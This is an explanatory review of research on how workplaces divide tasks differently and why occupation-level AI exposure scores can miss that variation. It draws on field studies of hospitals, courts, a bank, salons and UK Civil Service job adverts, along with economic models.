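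The hospital's radiologists were responsible for their own diagnoses, so each could decide how much weight to give a tool. Elsewhere, different people may buy the software, use it and make the decisions. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes Angèle Christin's comparison of two such fields. She did fieldwork at three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York from 2011 to 2015, then began gathering material on four criminal courts, one French and three American.

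Many web newsrooms use programs such as Chartbeat, which show in real time how many people are reading each article and for how long. Managers, who saw traffic as good evidence about what to publish, had the program installed on every computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. In some of the newsrooms, writers left the program closed, a few of them on principle. Managers could give everyone the tool but had less control over whether it affected the writing.

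People who did look at the numbers could also interpret them differently. Christin found that American and French journalists interpreted traffic figures differently, with different effects on the news they produced, according to a profile of her by the research institute Data & Society. Her comparison is close to Barley's design, with one kind of technology and one occupation in two settings, although her settings are countries as well as organisations.

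The courts had risk-assessment tools, which use a defendant's criminal record and social background to estimate how likely the person is to reoffend or fail to appear for trial. Supporters hoped courts would use them to release more low-risk people from crowded jails. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores. They wanted evidence of what the defendant had done. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors", and called the information that goes into the scores controversial. Some also distrusted the tools because for-profit companies had made them.

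People in both fields said they paid little attention to the algorithms, but professionals may decide less independently than they say. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions and separated the effect of a risk score from that of the recommendation attached to it. A recommendation to be lenient raised the use of lenient bail by 50%, independently of the score. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the system advised release. Judges could still overrule the recommendations, and they overruled lenient ones more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

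Judges can also use a score after making up their minds. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify harsher treatment. Together with Albright's result, this suggests that judges still have the final say but that the scores have changed how easily they can defend a decision. This effect is larger than Christin's interviews imply, though her courts may have used the tools less.

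A task list for judges could include "consult the risk score before setting bail", and a survey could show what share of judges do it. But the survey could not show whether judges change their minds because of the score or use it to justify decisions they have already made, so two courts with identical answers could be using the score in opposite ways.

Algorithms can also move authority to people who had little of it before. Brayne and Christin compared police officers with legal professionals and found that both resisted predictive algorithms, partly because they feared losing skills and closer surveillance by managers. Some stalled, and others obscured the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms shifted discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

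Few field studies have yet followed one AI tool into several workplaces, as Barley followed the scanner, and most cover a single organisation. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several single-organisation studies. When the Dutch police introduced software to predict crimes, they needed people to interpret its output for managers. These interpreters, whose job was new, gained influence over where and how officers worked. In a sales organisation, algorithms prevailed over the sales managers' own methods mainly because the managers made a tactical mistake and lost status, not necessarily because the algorithms were better.

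Both outcomes depended on local events, so they are hard to forecast from a list of tasks. But a single case cannot show what would have happened with the same software elsewhere. The Dutch interpreters could be specific to one police force, or they could appear in any organisation that buys predictions its managers cannot read. If they turned out to be common, statisticians could eventually add them to their list of occupations.

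### How managers divide the remaining tasks

The strongest case of managers redesigning jobs in different ways around one technology comes from the economists who developed the model of routine work. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) describe what happened in two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, after it introduced cheque imaging in 1994. They began visiting the bank in 1998, a few years before they published their model. They carried out 25 interviews over 15 months, watched each department work for about ten hours and obtained the bank's records on pay and productivity.

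The department downstairs processed 2.8 million cheques a day. The one upstairs handled the roughly 3% that needed individual attention, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that a customer wanted to stop. Before imaging, both departments spent much of their time moving paper, because a cheque could only be in one place at a time. The new system photographed each cheque, so anyone with permission could see it on a screen. By 1999, software could also read the amounts on about 57% of cheques.

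| Task | Who did it before | Who did it in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| **Downstairs** | | |
| Remove staples and face cheques the same way | Proof machine operator | Cheque preparer |
| Enter clearly written amounts | Proof machine operator | Computer |
| Decipher and enter unclear amounts | Proof machine operator | Keyer |
| Check that each deposit adds up | Proof machine operator | Image balancer |
| **Upstairs** | | |
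| Verify signatures on large cheques | Signature clerk | Exceptions clerk |
| Stop payments | Stop-payment clerk | Exceptions clerk |
| Handle overdrafts | Overdraft clerk | Exceptions clerk |
| Carry cheques between clerks | Separate staff | Computer |

Downstairs, managers split one broad job into three narrow ones and gave the remaining part to the computer. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. Everyone had earned about $10 an hour before the change. Afterwards, cheque preparers earned $9.51, image balancers $11 and the fastest keyers up to $13.50 (all in 1998 dollars).

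Upstairs, managers combined narrow jobs into a broad one, in which each clerk dealt with every kind of problem for a block of customers. Previously, a customer who was short of money might set off an overdraft, a stop payment and a signature check on the same cheque. Three clerks then searched the same box for it, and the customer might wrongly pay two fees. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks in focus groups what irritated them, and the clerks wanted to divide the work by customer. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions fell from 650 to 470, average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, and the bank began recruiting college graduates.

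The same technology therefore led to narrower jobs downstairs and broader jobs upstairs. As with the radiologists, the tasks on the two floors differed, and Autor and colleagues think this explains much of the result. Imaging made it easy to pass information between people, which favours specialisation when the steps are separate, as they were downstairs. Upstairs, a clerk who knew about a customer's stop payment could deal better with the overdraft that followed, so it made sense for one person to do both. Customer service also mattered more there.

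However, the technology did not require either design. Downstairs, the bank followed a standard template from the company that sold it the equipment. A manager told the economists that some other banks had introduced imaging and kept separate jobs for each type of exception. The argument about occupational averages needs this kind of comparison, of the same task and technology in different organisations, but this one rests on a single manager's remark, with no figures for the other banks.

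Autor and colleagues could also separate the effect of reorganising from that of the technology, because the bank reorganised the upstairs department before it introduced imaging. The number of clerks fell from 650 to 530 after the reorganisation and then to 470 after imaging, so two-thirds of the reduction came from the new division of labour and one-third from the technology. The two effects may not be fully independent, since managers might not have reorganised without expecting imaging to follow.

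A task list could record most of what the computer did, including that machines now read clear amounts and that nobody carries boxes of cheques between desks. But it would miss the change in the upstairs jobs, because overdrafts, stop payments and signatures would all stay on the list. Even their average shares would look the same if the mix of exceptions did not change.

Before the change, 620 clerks handled exceptions, not counting the 30 who carried cheques, and 424 of them (68%) worked on overdrafts. Suppose new software could halve the time spent on overdrafts but did nothing for the other tasks. In a bank with separate jobs, 68% of the clerks would be fully exposed and the rest not at all. In a bank with combined jobs and the same mix of work, each clerk would be 68% exposed. The occupation's score would be 0.68 in both banks, and both could save 34% of their clerks' time, so the score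 would be a good guide to the total time saved.

The occupation-level measure would be a poor guide to what happened to individual people. In the first bank, the change would affect only the overdraft clerks, some of whom might lose their jobs, while the stop-payment clerks would notice nothing. In the second, everyone would have about a third of the day free for other work. The share of workers with more than half of their work exposed, a common national statistic, would be 68% in the first bank and 100% in the second.

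Many economists expect competition to eventually remove such differences by rewarding the most efficient design. Autor and colleagues suspected that Cabot's broad jobs would prevail, but not enough time had passed to tell. Their evidence suggests that the process can be slow. Most of the savings upstairs needed no new technology, so the bank could have had them years earlier. When the economists asked why it had not reorganised in the late 1980s, managers said they had been busy absorbing the banks it had bought.

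## How much tasks vary within one occupation

Two hospitals, three radiology departments and one bank show that workplaces can divide the same work differently. To find out how much such differences amount to, researchers need the tasks of many individual workers. A difference between two workers' tasks can have four sources:

total variation = variation between occupations + variation between employers within an occupation + variation between colleagues in the same occupation + errors in the data

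An exposure score built from O*NET captures only the first of the four, while Barley's argument is mostly about the second. No data set separates all four cleanly, and most combine two or three.

### Workers' own reports

Autor and Handel surveyed individual Americans about their work and used the answers of 1,333 people in 241 occupations. They condensed the answers into three scales. The abstract scale combines the length of the documents people read at work, how often they use high-school or harder mathematics, how often they face problems that take half an hour or more to solve, and how much of the day they spend managing others. The routine scale combines time spent on short, repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students. The manual scale is based on a single question about time spent on physical tasks.

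They then checked how well a person's occupation predicted each scale, and found correlations of 0.73, 0.69 and 0.79. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that lies between occupations, which is about 53%, 48% and 62%. The rest lies within occupations.

| Scale | Variation within occupations | After correcting for small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 47% | 57% |
| Routine | 52% | 64% |
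| Manual | 38% | 46% |

There were only five or six respondents per occupation, so the 241 occupational labels would appear to explain about 18% of the variation even if people had answered at random. The last column corrects for this with the standard adjustment (adjusted R-squared). Reporting errors make occupation appear to explain less, because a person who misjudges how the day went adds to the apparent variation within the occupation. With or without the adjustment, roughly half of the measured variation is between people with the same occupational label.

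Most of the variation in tasks within an occupation has little to do with workers' traits, at least those the survey covered. Adding education, experience, sex, race and language to the occupational labels raised the share of variation explained from 53% to 55% for abstract tasks, from 48% to 49% for routine tasks and from 62% to 65% for manual tasks. Language was the clearest exception, as people who took the survey in Spanish scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks than otherwise similar people in the same occupation.

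The remaining variation could come from differences between employers, unmeasured differences between workers, or error. The survey questioned individuals rather than whole workplaces, so its data can't show how much each contributes. According to Autor and Handel, industrial psychologists tend to treat all variation within an occupation as error. If they were right, workers' own answers would not help to predict their pay once their occupation was known, because random mistakes in the answers don't affect wages.

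Workers' answers about their own tasks helped predict their pay. Among people in the same occupation, those one standard deviation higher on the abstract scale earned about 7% more, and those one standard deviation higher on the manual scale earned about 14% less. O*NET's occupational averages for the same three kinds of task accounted for 25% of the variation in pay, and adding workers' own answers raised this to 37%. The answers still predicted pay after Autor and Handel also controlled for education, experience, sex, race and the survey's own occupational averages.

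The task answers explain less additional variation in pay than these figures suggest. A model that included every occupational label and all the personal traits explained 65% of the variation, and adding the task answers raised this to 67%. Autor and Handel concede that something they did not measure could affect both a person's pay and how that person describes the job. They doubt that this is the main explanation but cannot rule it out.

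### From 47% to 9%

Variation this large could change a forecast that treats every worker in an occupation alike. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) tested this on Frey and Osborne's forecast, which gave each occupation one probability of automation. They used the Survey of Adult Skills, in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to American workers' answers, then used that relationship to give each worker a separate probability.

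Arntz and colleagues found that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable. OnLabor's *New OECD Study Finds Lower Job Threat from Robots* reports that their figure for the United States was also 9%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

Arntz and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people in "high-risk" occupations still do many tasks that are hard to automate. Their best-known example is bookkeeping clerks, an occupation to which Frey and Osborne gave a 98% probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of people in it did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

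The statistical method probably explains some of the gap too. Both studies count a job as high-risk if its probability is above 70%. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so many occupations are far above that threshold. Workers' answers predict those probabilities only loosely, so the predicted values stay closer to the average and fewer exceed 70%.

Suppose half of all jobs had a 0.9 probability of automation and the other half 0.1, giving an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If workers' answers had a correlation of 0.6 with these probabilities, the probabilities predicted from those answers would still average 0.5, but their standard deviation would be 0.24. If the predictions followed a bell curve, about 20% of jobs would exceed 0.7, compared with 50% before. The count of high-risk jobs would fall by more than half simply because the prediction was imprecise.

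Frey and Osborne have objected to something else in the method. Arntz and colleagues' predictions also draw on personal characteristics such as sex, age, education and income, so two people who do exactly the same work can come out with different risks. This is a fair complaint if the question is what a machine can do. (It matters less for a count of how many people are likely to be affected.)

A second OECD team used the same survey, but with finer occupational categories and measures closer to the abilities that Frey and Osborne thought machines lacked. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) reports that the team made estimates for individual jobs in 32 countries and estimated that about 14% were highly automatable. The two OECD figures cover different sets of countries, but both are far below 47%, so the broad conclusion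 does not depend on one team's choices.

Arntz and colleagues also found that the share of automatable jobs varied between countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They suggest that this may reflect differences in workplace organisation, earlier investment in automation and education. If workplace organisation is part of the reason, employers in different countries give people with similar work different sets of tasks, but the survey does not record this directly.

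### What employers contribute

*The Inner Beauty of Firms* (Kohlhepp, 2023) uses data from a company that sells management software to hair salons. The data cover 445 salons, 9,179 stylists and 10.8 million services, and show which stylist did each service, how long the appointment took and what the customer paid.

In two appointments in March 2021, salons in the same zip code divided cosmetologists' work differently. At one salon, a single stylist did a customer's cut, highlights and treatment. At the other, different people did a customer's cut and colour.

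Kohlhepp needed a number for how finely a salon divides its work, and took one from information theory:

*I* = Σ *B*<sub>i,k</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>[*B*<sub>i,k</sub> / (*e*<sub>i</sub> × *t*<sub>k</sub>)]

Here *B*<sub>i,k</sub> is the share of the salon's total working time that stylist *i* spends on task *k*, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the stylist's share of all working time, and *t*<sub>k</sub> is the task's share. Suppose two salons each spend a half, a quarter and a quarter of their working time on three tasks. In one, every stylist has the same mix of tasks, so *I* is zero. In the other, one stylist does only the first task, another only the second and a third only the last, so *I* = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5.

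The employer therefore affects both what colleagues do on average and how much they differ from each other. In a survey, stylists in the first salon would show no variation, while those in the second would vary as much as the mix of work allows.

Kohlhepp divided each salon's score by the highest score its mix of tasks permitted, and the results ranged from 0 to 1. About 90% of the variation came from lasting differences between salons and less than 1% from changes common to all of them over time. Each salon has one score per quarter, so the calculation compares salons with one another and with themselves in other quarters, and it doesn't show how much employers account for differences between stylists. The results show that salons stick to their own ways of dividing work, which counts against the expectation that competition will soon make them alike.

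Kohlhepp estimates from a model of Manhattan salons that the quarter with the lowest organising costs give 90% of tasks to a specialist in that task, compared with 67% in the quarter with the highest. These figures are less certain than the appointment records because Kohlhepp has to infer from the model who is a specialist.

Salons that divide work more finely have higher revenue, higher prices and more returning customers. Kohlhepp concludes that some firms find it easier to coordinate specialists and so offer better quality. Wealthier customers could also produce this pattern, because his comparison adjusts for county but not neighbourhood. The salons in his data are larger and more expensive than most, and he thinks this makes the variation among them smaller than in the country as a whole.

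A study of German plants found similar variation across a much wider range of work. *Tasks, Occupations, and Wage Inequality in an Open Economy* (Becker, Egger and colleagues, 2019) combined surveys of workers' tasks with records linking workers to their plants. Larger plants organised production into more occupations, and their workers performed fewer tasks than people in the same occupation at smaller plants. A statistical agency could capture this variation fairly easily by publishing each occupation's averages by workplace size, which O*NET does not do.

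How an employer divides tasks also affects pay. In *Job Turf or Variety* (2020), the sociologist Nathan Wilmers used data from American labour unions on workers and their tasks. Workers earned less when their employer cut the variety of their tasks, and more when they had a task largely to themselves, which he calls job turf. Giving a task to one worker can create turf for that worker and reduce variety for the others. This may partly explain why Autor and Handel found that workers' own tasks predicted pay within an occupation.

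### Job adverts in the UK Civil Service

The largest dataset on differences within a single employer comes from the British government. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) analysed 283,484 vacancies that 83 departments advertised between February 2018 and May 2026. An AI model extracted 2.7 million tasks from the adverts. Eight models from different companies then rated each task from 0 to 1 for the share of its content that current AI systems could perform, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

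They gave each task three-quarters of the weight of the one before it, assuming that adverts list the main duties first. In an advert with eight tasks, the first has 28% of the weight and the last 4%. They based the three-quarters figure on conversations with hiring managers. Nobody has tested it, but other weights gave similar results. They also weighted the adverts to match the workforce of about 490,000 full-time posts. The average job had an exposure of 0.363.

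The researchers then divided the variation in exposure into parts. They call each advertised job a "role". A profession is one of the Civil Service's 31 broad fields of work, such as economics or law, and a grade is a level of seniority. The remaining parts in the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Source of the variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks inside one job | 0.0145 | 65.3% |
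| Between groups of jobs that differ in profession or grade | 0.0009 | 4.0% |
| Between departments, for the same profession and grade | 0.0021 | 9.4% |
| Between jobs with the same profession, grade and department | 0.0047 | 21.3% |

The 65.3% figure means most jobs contain both tasks AI could do and tasks it could not, and this would be true even if every employer in the country organised work identically.

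Technologists at the invented hospitals A and B scored 0.35 and 0.05. The total variance in the exposure of their tasks is 0.11, of which 80% lies inside the jobs and 20% between the hospitals. If both hospitals divided technologists' time in the average way, the total would still be 0.11, but all of it would lie inside the jobs. A large share of the variation can therefore lie inside jobs whether the hospitals are identical or their scores differ sevenfold.

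In the other rows, differences between jobs account for 34.7% of the total variation. Profession and grade explain 4.0 percentage points of this. The other 30.7 points, about 89% of the variation between jobs, are differences between jobs with the same profession and grade. Ledingham and colleagues conclude that occupation-level scores would miss most of the differences between jobs.

In absolute terms, exposure varies moderately between jobs in the same profession and grade. This variation makes up 30.7% of the total variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a profession and grade has an average exposure of 0.36, about two-thirds of its jobs would lie between 0.28 and 0.44. That range is about as wide as the gap between the least and most exposed professions, which average 0.31 and 0.48.

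The 4.0% probably understates how much a good occupational classification could explain. O*NET's occupations are much narrower than the Civil Service's professions. One profession, Operational Delivery, accounts for 53% of the advertised jobs and includes both tax authority clerks and court staff, who would have separate entries in O*NET. For the same reason, some of the 9.4% between departments may reflect differences between occupations. A tax office and a court do different work, so the 9.4% isn't clean evidence that organisations do the same work differently.

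Some of the variance in the last row may come from which tasks each advert happened to list. Suppose all the jobs in a group drew on one pool of tasks, and each advert listed eight of them at random. With the study's weights and its typical spread of ratings, the adverts' averages would still have a variance of about 0.003, roughly two-thirds of the 0.0047 in the table. This is an extreme case, because hiring managers do not choose duties at random, but it suggests treating the 21.3% as an upper limit on real differences between the jobs as described.

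Adverts can also hide differences between jobs. Managers often reuse old job descriptions, and the 4% of vacancies that each advertised ten or more jobs accounted for almost half of all the jobs. Everyone recruited through a national campaign for prison officers gets the same score, whichever prison they end up in.

The ratings add some error as well. Fifteen people who develop and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service rated 71 of the tasks. Their average rating correlated at 0.89 with the models' average, although the reviewers often disagreed with one another. Older versions of two of the models gave ratings about 0.1 lower and ranked jobs rather differently, with job scores that correlated at only 0.54 and 0.36 with those of the newer versions. Which jobs look most exposed therefore depends partly on when someone does the rating.

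### National lists and the government's own jobs

Ledingham and colleagues also compared three professions' adverts with O*NET and with ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. These are the average exposures:

| Profession | Civil Service adverts | O*NET list | ISCO-08 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| HR managers | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

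The national and international lists give figures close to the government's own for HR managers and lawyers, but well above them for economists. The ISCO-08 list for economists consists largely of forecasting and analysing data, whereas the 2,818 adverts for government economists cover jobs at different levels of seniority and in different areas of policy. The O*NET list also includes teaching economics and acting as an expert witness, which few civil servants are likely to do. An employer relying on these lists would not know in advance for which professions they were roughly right.

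### Exposure and later recruitment

If exposure scores matter to employers, they might have recruited less for jobs with higher scores once good AI models became available. Ledingham and colleagues tested this by grouping the jobs by department, profession and grade, which gave 949 groups with enough adverts. They measured each group's exposure from adverts published between October 2019 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and compared later recruitment with recruitment in that period.

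Groups with higher exposure advertised fewer jobs afterwards. For a group of median size, which advertised three jobs a month, exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 4.8% fewer advertised jobs in the first year, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The difference was 10.4% in the second and third years and 11.5% in the first five months of the fourth. The result held when the researchers changed the minimum group size, dropped the largest groups or allowed for a government target to cut administrative staff.

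They also tested whether recruitment held up better in jobs whose tasks varied more in their exposure to AI. In theory, workers in such jobs can move their time from the tasks AI takes over to those it cannot do. The estimate had the expected sign in every year, but it was not reliably different from zero and changed with the choice of groups. The group's average exposure predicted recruitment better than the variation between tasks did. This gives some support to economists who work with averages, although these averages came from the employer's adverts rather than a national list.

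More exposed groups were already falling behind between October 2021 and November 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, which weakens the result. Measured on the same scale as the other figures, this earlier decline was about 6% relative to the period before October 2020. It may reflect the recovery from the pandemic, when recruitment collapsed and then rebounded. The decline after ChatGPT's release remained when the researchers used only the previous 17 months as the baseline, but something other than AI was evidently affecting these groups.

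The other check, which used published staff numbers, showed a decline in the more exposed groups, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The check had only six annual figures per group, so it is weak evidence either way. The researchers had no data on which departments used AI, and they do not claim that AI caused the fall in recruitment.

They also asked an AI model to redesign 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. Posts fell from 1,256 to 1,176, but the number of distinct jobs fell much further, from 603 to 496, because the model usually merged overlapping jobs. It never cut a post from a senior job. In a separate exercise with 10,000 individual jobs, it mostly replaced exposed tasks with checking AI output. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, checking and similar work rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, and average exposure hardly changed. No manager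 has reviewed these designs, so they show one model's proposals rather than what the Civil Service would do.

### Which tasks, but not how

Even with a larger sample, all these data would still record which tasks belong to a job, and sometimes how long the tasks take, but very little about how people do them.

Even the list of tasks can be unreliable. Ledingham and colleagues point out that job adverts are meant to attract applicants, so they tend to describe the most interesting parts of the work and leave out routine administration, which is probably more exposed to automation. Workers who answer surveys aren't trying to attract applicants, but they can understand a question differently from the people who wrote it.

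In an earlier version of their paper, Autor and Handel describe a problem with their question about short, repetitive tasks. They meant it to measure routine tasks, as Autor, Levy and Murnane define them. But 63% of transport workers said they did repetitive tasks almost all the time, compared with 47% of clerical workers. Many respondents apparently took "repetitive" to mean tedious, which driving the same route every day can be.

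The Civil Service ratings show the same difficulty from the rater's side. One advert from the tax authority listed "photocopying and scanning documents". Of the eight models, three rated the task 0, one 0.1 and the others between 0.6 and 1. The explanation for the low ratings was that somebody has to stand at the machine and handle the paper, while most of the high ratings were based on the assumption that software could run the process. Either could be right, depending on how the office does the work, which the advert does not describe.

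A task list from Barley's technologists would have had the same problem. Technologists at both hospitals could truthfully have said that they consulted a radiologist about the settings, but those at Suburban tended to propose settings while those at Urban tended to ask for orders.

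## The argument against occupation-level scores, premise by premise

Barley set out his objections to task-by-task forecasts in two texts from 2020. One is *How Should We Study Intelligent Technologies’ Implications for Work and Employment?*, a chapter he wrote with Matthew Beane, who has studied surgical robots. Barley and Beane think most research on AI and jobs takes an "isolationist" view of technology, because it looks at a tool apart from the other components it needs. They also call its view of work "reductionist", because it breaks a job into tasks and assumes that automating one of them directly changes employment.

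According to Willems and colleagues, who build on the chapter, Barley and Beane object that this approach treats a technology's effects as the same everywhere, although field studies have found few consistent patterns. It also makes researchers less likely to notice how workplaces differ and what they have in common. Barley and Beane propose studying role systems instead, meaning people's tasks and the relationships those tasks create. In an example from Barley's book, the da Vinci surgical robot changed surgeons' work in the expected way, but hospitals also found it hard to train new surgeons on it, and the whole surgical team had to work differently. Someone rating the task "perform surgery" would have no reason to consider how new surgeons are trained.

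In the other text, *Beyond design and use*, Bailey and Barley (2020) think discussions of AI and work gloss over four things: variation in how people use a technology, power, ideology, and institutions. With better data, a score might include the first of these, but not the other three.

Applied to occupation-level exposure scores, the critics' case runs as follows:

1. A score gives every job in an occupation the same value.
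2. Jobs in an occupation differ between organisations.
3. Nobody can cut a task out of a job without changing the tasks around it.
4. Who does which task is partly a result of the technology's arrival, so a list made beforehand cannot contain it.
5. These differences shape what happens to workers.

### When an average is enough

Any score calculated from a national task list has one value per occupation. For example, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that Germany's public Job-Futuromat website divides the number of an occupation's core tasks that machines could do by its total number of core tasks. In November 2024 this gave 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors.

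Differences between employers do not always matter. If machines could do every task on the list for tax clerks, their score is 100% however an office divides those tasks among them. The list for auditors mixes tasks that machines could and could not do, so one firm's auditors could be well above 57% and another's well below it.

The best defence of the scores accepts that such differences exist, and that much of the variation in tasks lies within occupations. If a technology's effect at each employer is proportional to exposure there, the differences cancel out in the total. Suppose employer *o* has *n*<sub>o</sub> workers with an exposure of *e*<sub>o</sub>, and the technology saves a fraction *c* of the exposed work. Then

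total saving = Σ<sub>o</sub> *c* × *n*<sub>o</sub> × *e*<sub>o</sub> = *c* × *N* × *ē*

Here *N* is the number of workers in the occupation and *ē* is their average exposure. Nobody needs to know any single employer's figure.

This fails if effects begin only above a threshold. The table below uses four invented occupations with 1,000 workers each. In the third column, every employer cuts a share of its posts equal to a quarter of its exposure. In the last column, an employer does this only if its exposure is above 0.5, because smaller savings would not cover the cost of reorganising the work.

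| Exposure at each employer | Occupation's score | Posts lost, proportional effect | Posts lost, effect only above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 everywhere | 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 at half, 0.6 at the other half | 0.4 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.6 everywhere | 0.6 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.4 at half, 0.8 at the other half | 0.6 | 150 | 100 |

A forecaster who has only the scores can get the third column right. For the last column, they would predict no losses in either occupation that scores 0.4 and 150 in either that scores 0.6. If the country has the two occupations whose employers differ, the forecast is 75 posts too low for the one that scores 0.4 and 50 too high for the one that scores 0.6. The forecast total of 150 is still not far from the true 175, because one occupation lies below the threshold and the other above it, so the errors partly cancel. If nearly all occupations scored below the threshold,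 the forecast would be too low for the whole country.

The size of the error also depends on how close the average is to the threshold. Among British civil servants in the same profession and grade, job exposure has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the average is 0.36 and exposure follows a bell curve, about 4% of jobs exceed a threshold of 0.5, while the average implies that none do. About 31% exceed a threshold of 0.4.

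Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives a good reason to expect thresholds. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which he describes an "autonomy threshold". Below it, AI helps a worker, as cruise control helps a driver, and above it AI can do the task alone. Garicano thinks the threshold is higher where the work is messier, so two employers with the same software could be on opposite sides of it.

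The other reason is the cost of adoption. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. Suppose an employer has 200 workers who cost $60,000 a year each, and the task takes up one-twentieth of their time. Automating it saves at most $600,000 a year, so the investment takes nearly 17 years to pay back. If the task is the only one the workers still do, automating it saves $12 million a year and recovers the investment in ten months.

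Employers partly decide how many tasks a job contains. At Cabot Bank, deciphering unclear amounts had been one of a proof machine operator's four tasks, but it became most of a keyer's job when managers split up the operators' work. Software that could read bad handwriting would have threatened a keyer's whole job but only part of an operator's, so the split made part of the operators' work easier to automate. A commenter on Imas's essay adds that workers in jobs with many connected tasks could become steadily more valuable until shortly before their employers replace them.

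### Tasks that depend on each other

The claim that nobody can remove a task without changing the others is too strong if taken literally. Some tasks can disappear with little effect on the rest except to free up time. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that automates expense reports for academic economists. But they count even the freed time as a ripple effect, because workers spend it on other tasks, which can raise output enough to limit or reverse job losses.

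Critics from organisation studies are concerned with more than time. Cohen (2016), in *Jobs as Gordian Knots*, objects to treating jobs as separate units that employers design and dissolve one by one. She describes jobs as systems of ties, within and beyond the organisation, that hold them in place and explain how they change. Economists have recently built some of this dependence into models, a considerable concession to Barley and Beane.

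The simplest link between tasks is that they compete for the same hours. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, treat an occupation as a bundle in which each worker must do every task, including those the worker is bad at. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on all the others in proportion. The resulting change in a worker's log wage is

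change from the shift in tasks = *α* × (*s*<sub>rest</sub> − *s*<sub>auto</sub>)

Here *α* is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, *s*<sub>auto</sub> is the worker's skill at it, and *s*<sub>rest</sub> is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by their importance. Another term, the same for everyone in the occupation, covers the usual gains and losses from automation.

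Suppose two lawyers both spend 40% of their time on documents and 60% with clients. The first has a skill of 1.0 with documents and 0.5 with clients, and the second has the reverse. If software takes over the documents, the first lawyer's log wage changes by 0.4 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.2, so the wage falls by about 18%. The second lawyer's log wage rises by 0.2, so the wage rises by about 22%. Both lawyers have the same occupation-level exposure score.

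To estimate such effects, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and inferred people's skills from their wages and occupations in a long-running American survey. One kind of task took more than half the time in only 2% of occupations. They project that AI will hurt people who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information, and that many of them will leave. They expect people in the same jobs who are better with customers to gain, and newcomers whose weakness at the automated tasks had kept them out to gain most. They conclude that exposure measures show "potential for change", not losses for individuals.

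In Freund and Mann (2026), a later version with a fuller model of the economy, moderate exposure benefits workers on average. According to slides by Freund (2026), AI raises the return to social skills, lowers the return to analytical skills and has a mildly progressive effect on the distribution of earnings.

All these results come from a model with strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone in an occupation has the same task weights, so they all divide their time in the same proportions wherever they work. This assumption matters especially for Barley's argument. Freund and Mann acknowledge that their analysis largely leaves out differences between firms. They explain why two technologists in the same hospital might fare differently, but in their model the technologists at Suburban and Urban have the same job.

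Tasks can also depend on each other for quality. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, adapt a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their model the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one badly done task spoils the rest. A worker with *h* hours and *n* tasks gives each task *h*/*n* hours and produces a quality of *a* × *h*/*n* on each, where *a* is the worker's productivity. If machines take over *k* tasks at quality *θ*, the worker divides the same hours among fewer tasks, and output becomes

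*Y* = *θ*<sup>k</sup> × (*a* × *h* / (*n* − *k*))<sup>n−k</sup>

Suppose a job has four equal tasks and the worker starts with a quality of 1 on each, so output is also 1. In the third column of the table, machines match this original quality. The last column gives the lowest machine quality at which output does not fall.

| Tasks automated | Share of the job exposed | Output | Lowest machine quality that keeps output at 1 |
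|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 25% | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a job with four tasks, a machine less than half as good as the worker at one task can still raise output, because the worker can concentrate on the other three. With up to three tasks exposed (75%), the worker still produces more than before. At 100%, the employer can get the original output without a worker. A score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 does not show this change from raising the worker's output to making the worker unnecessary.

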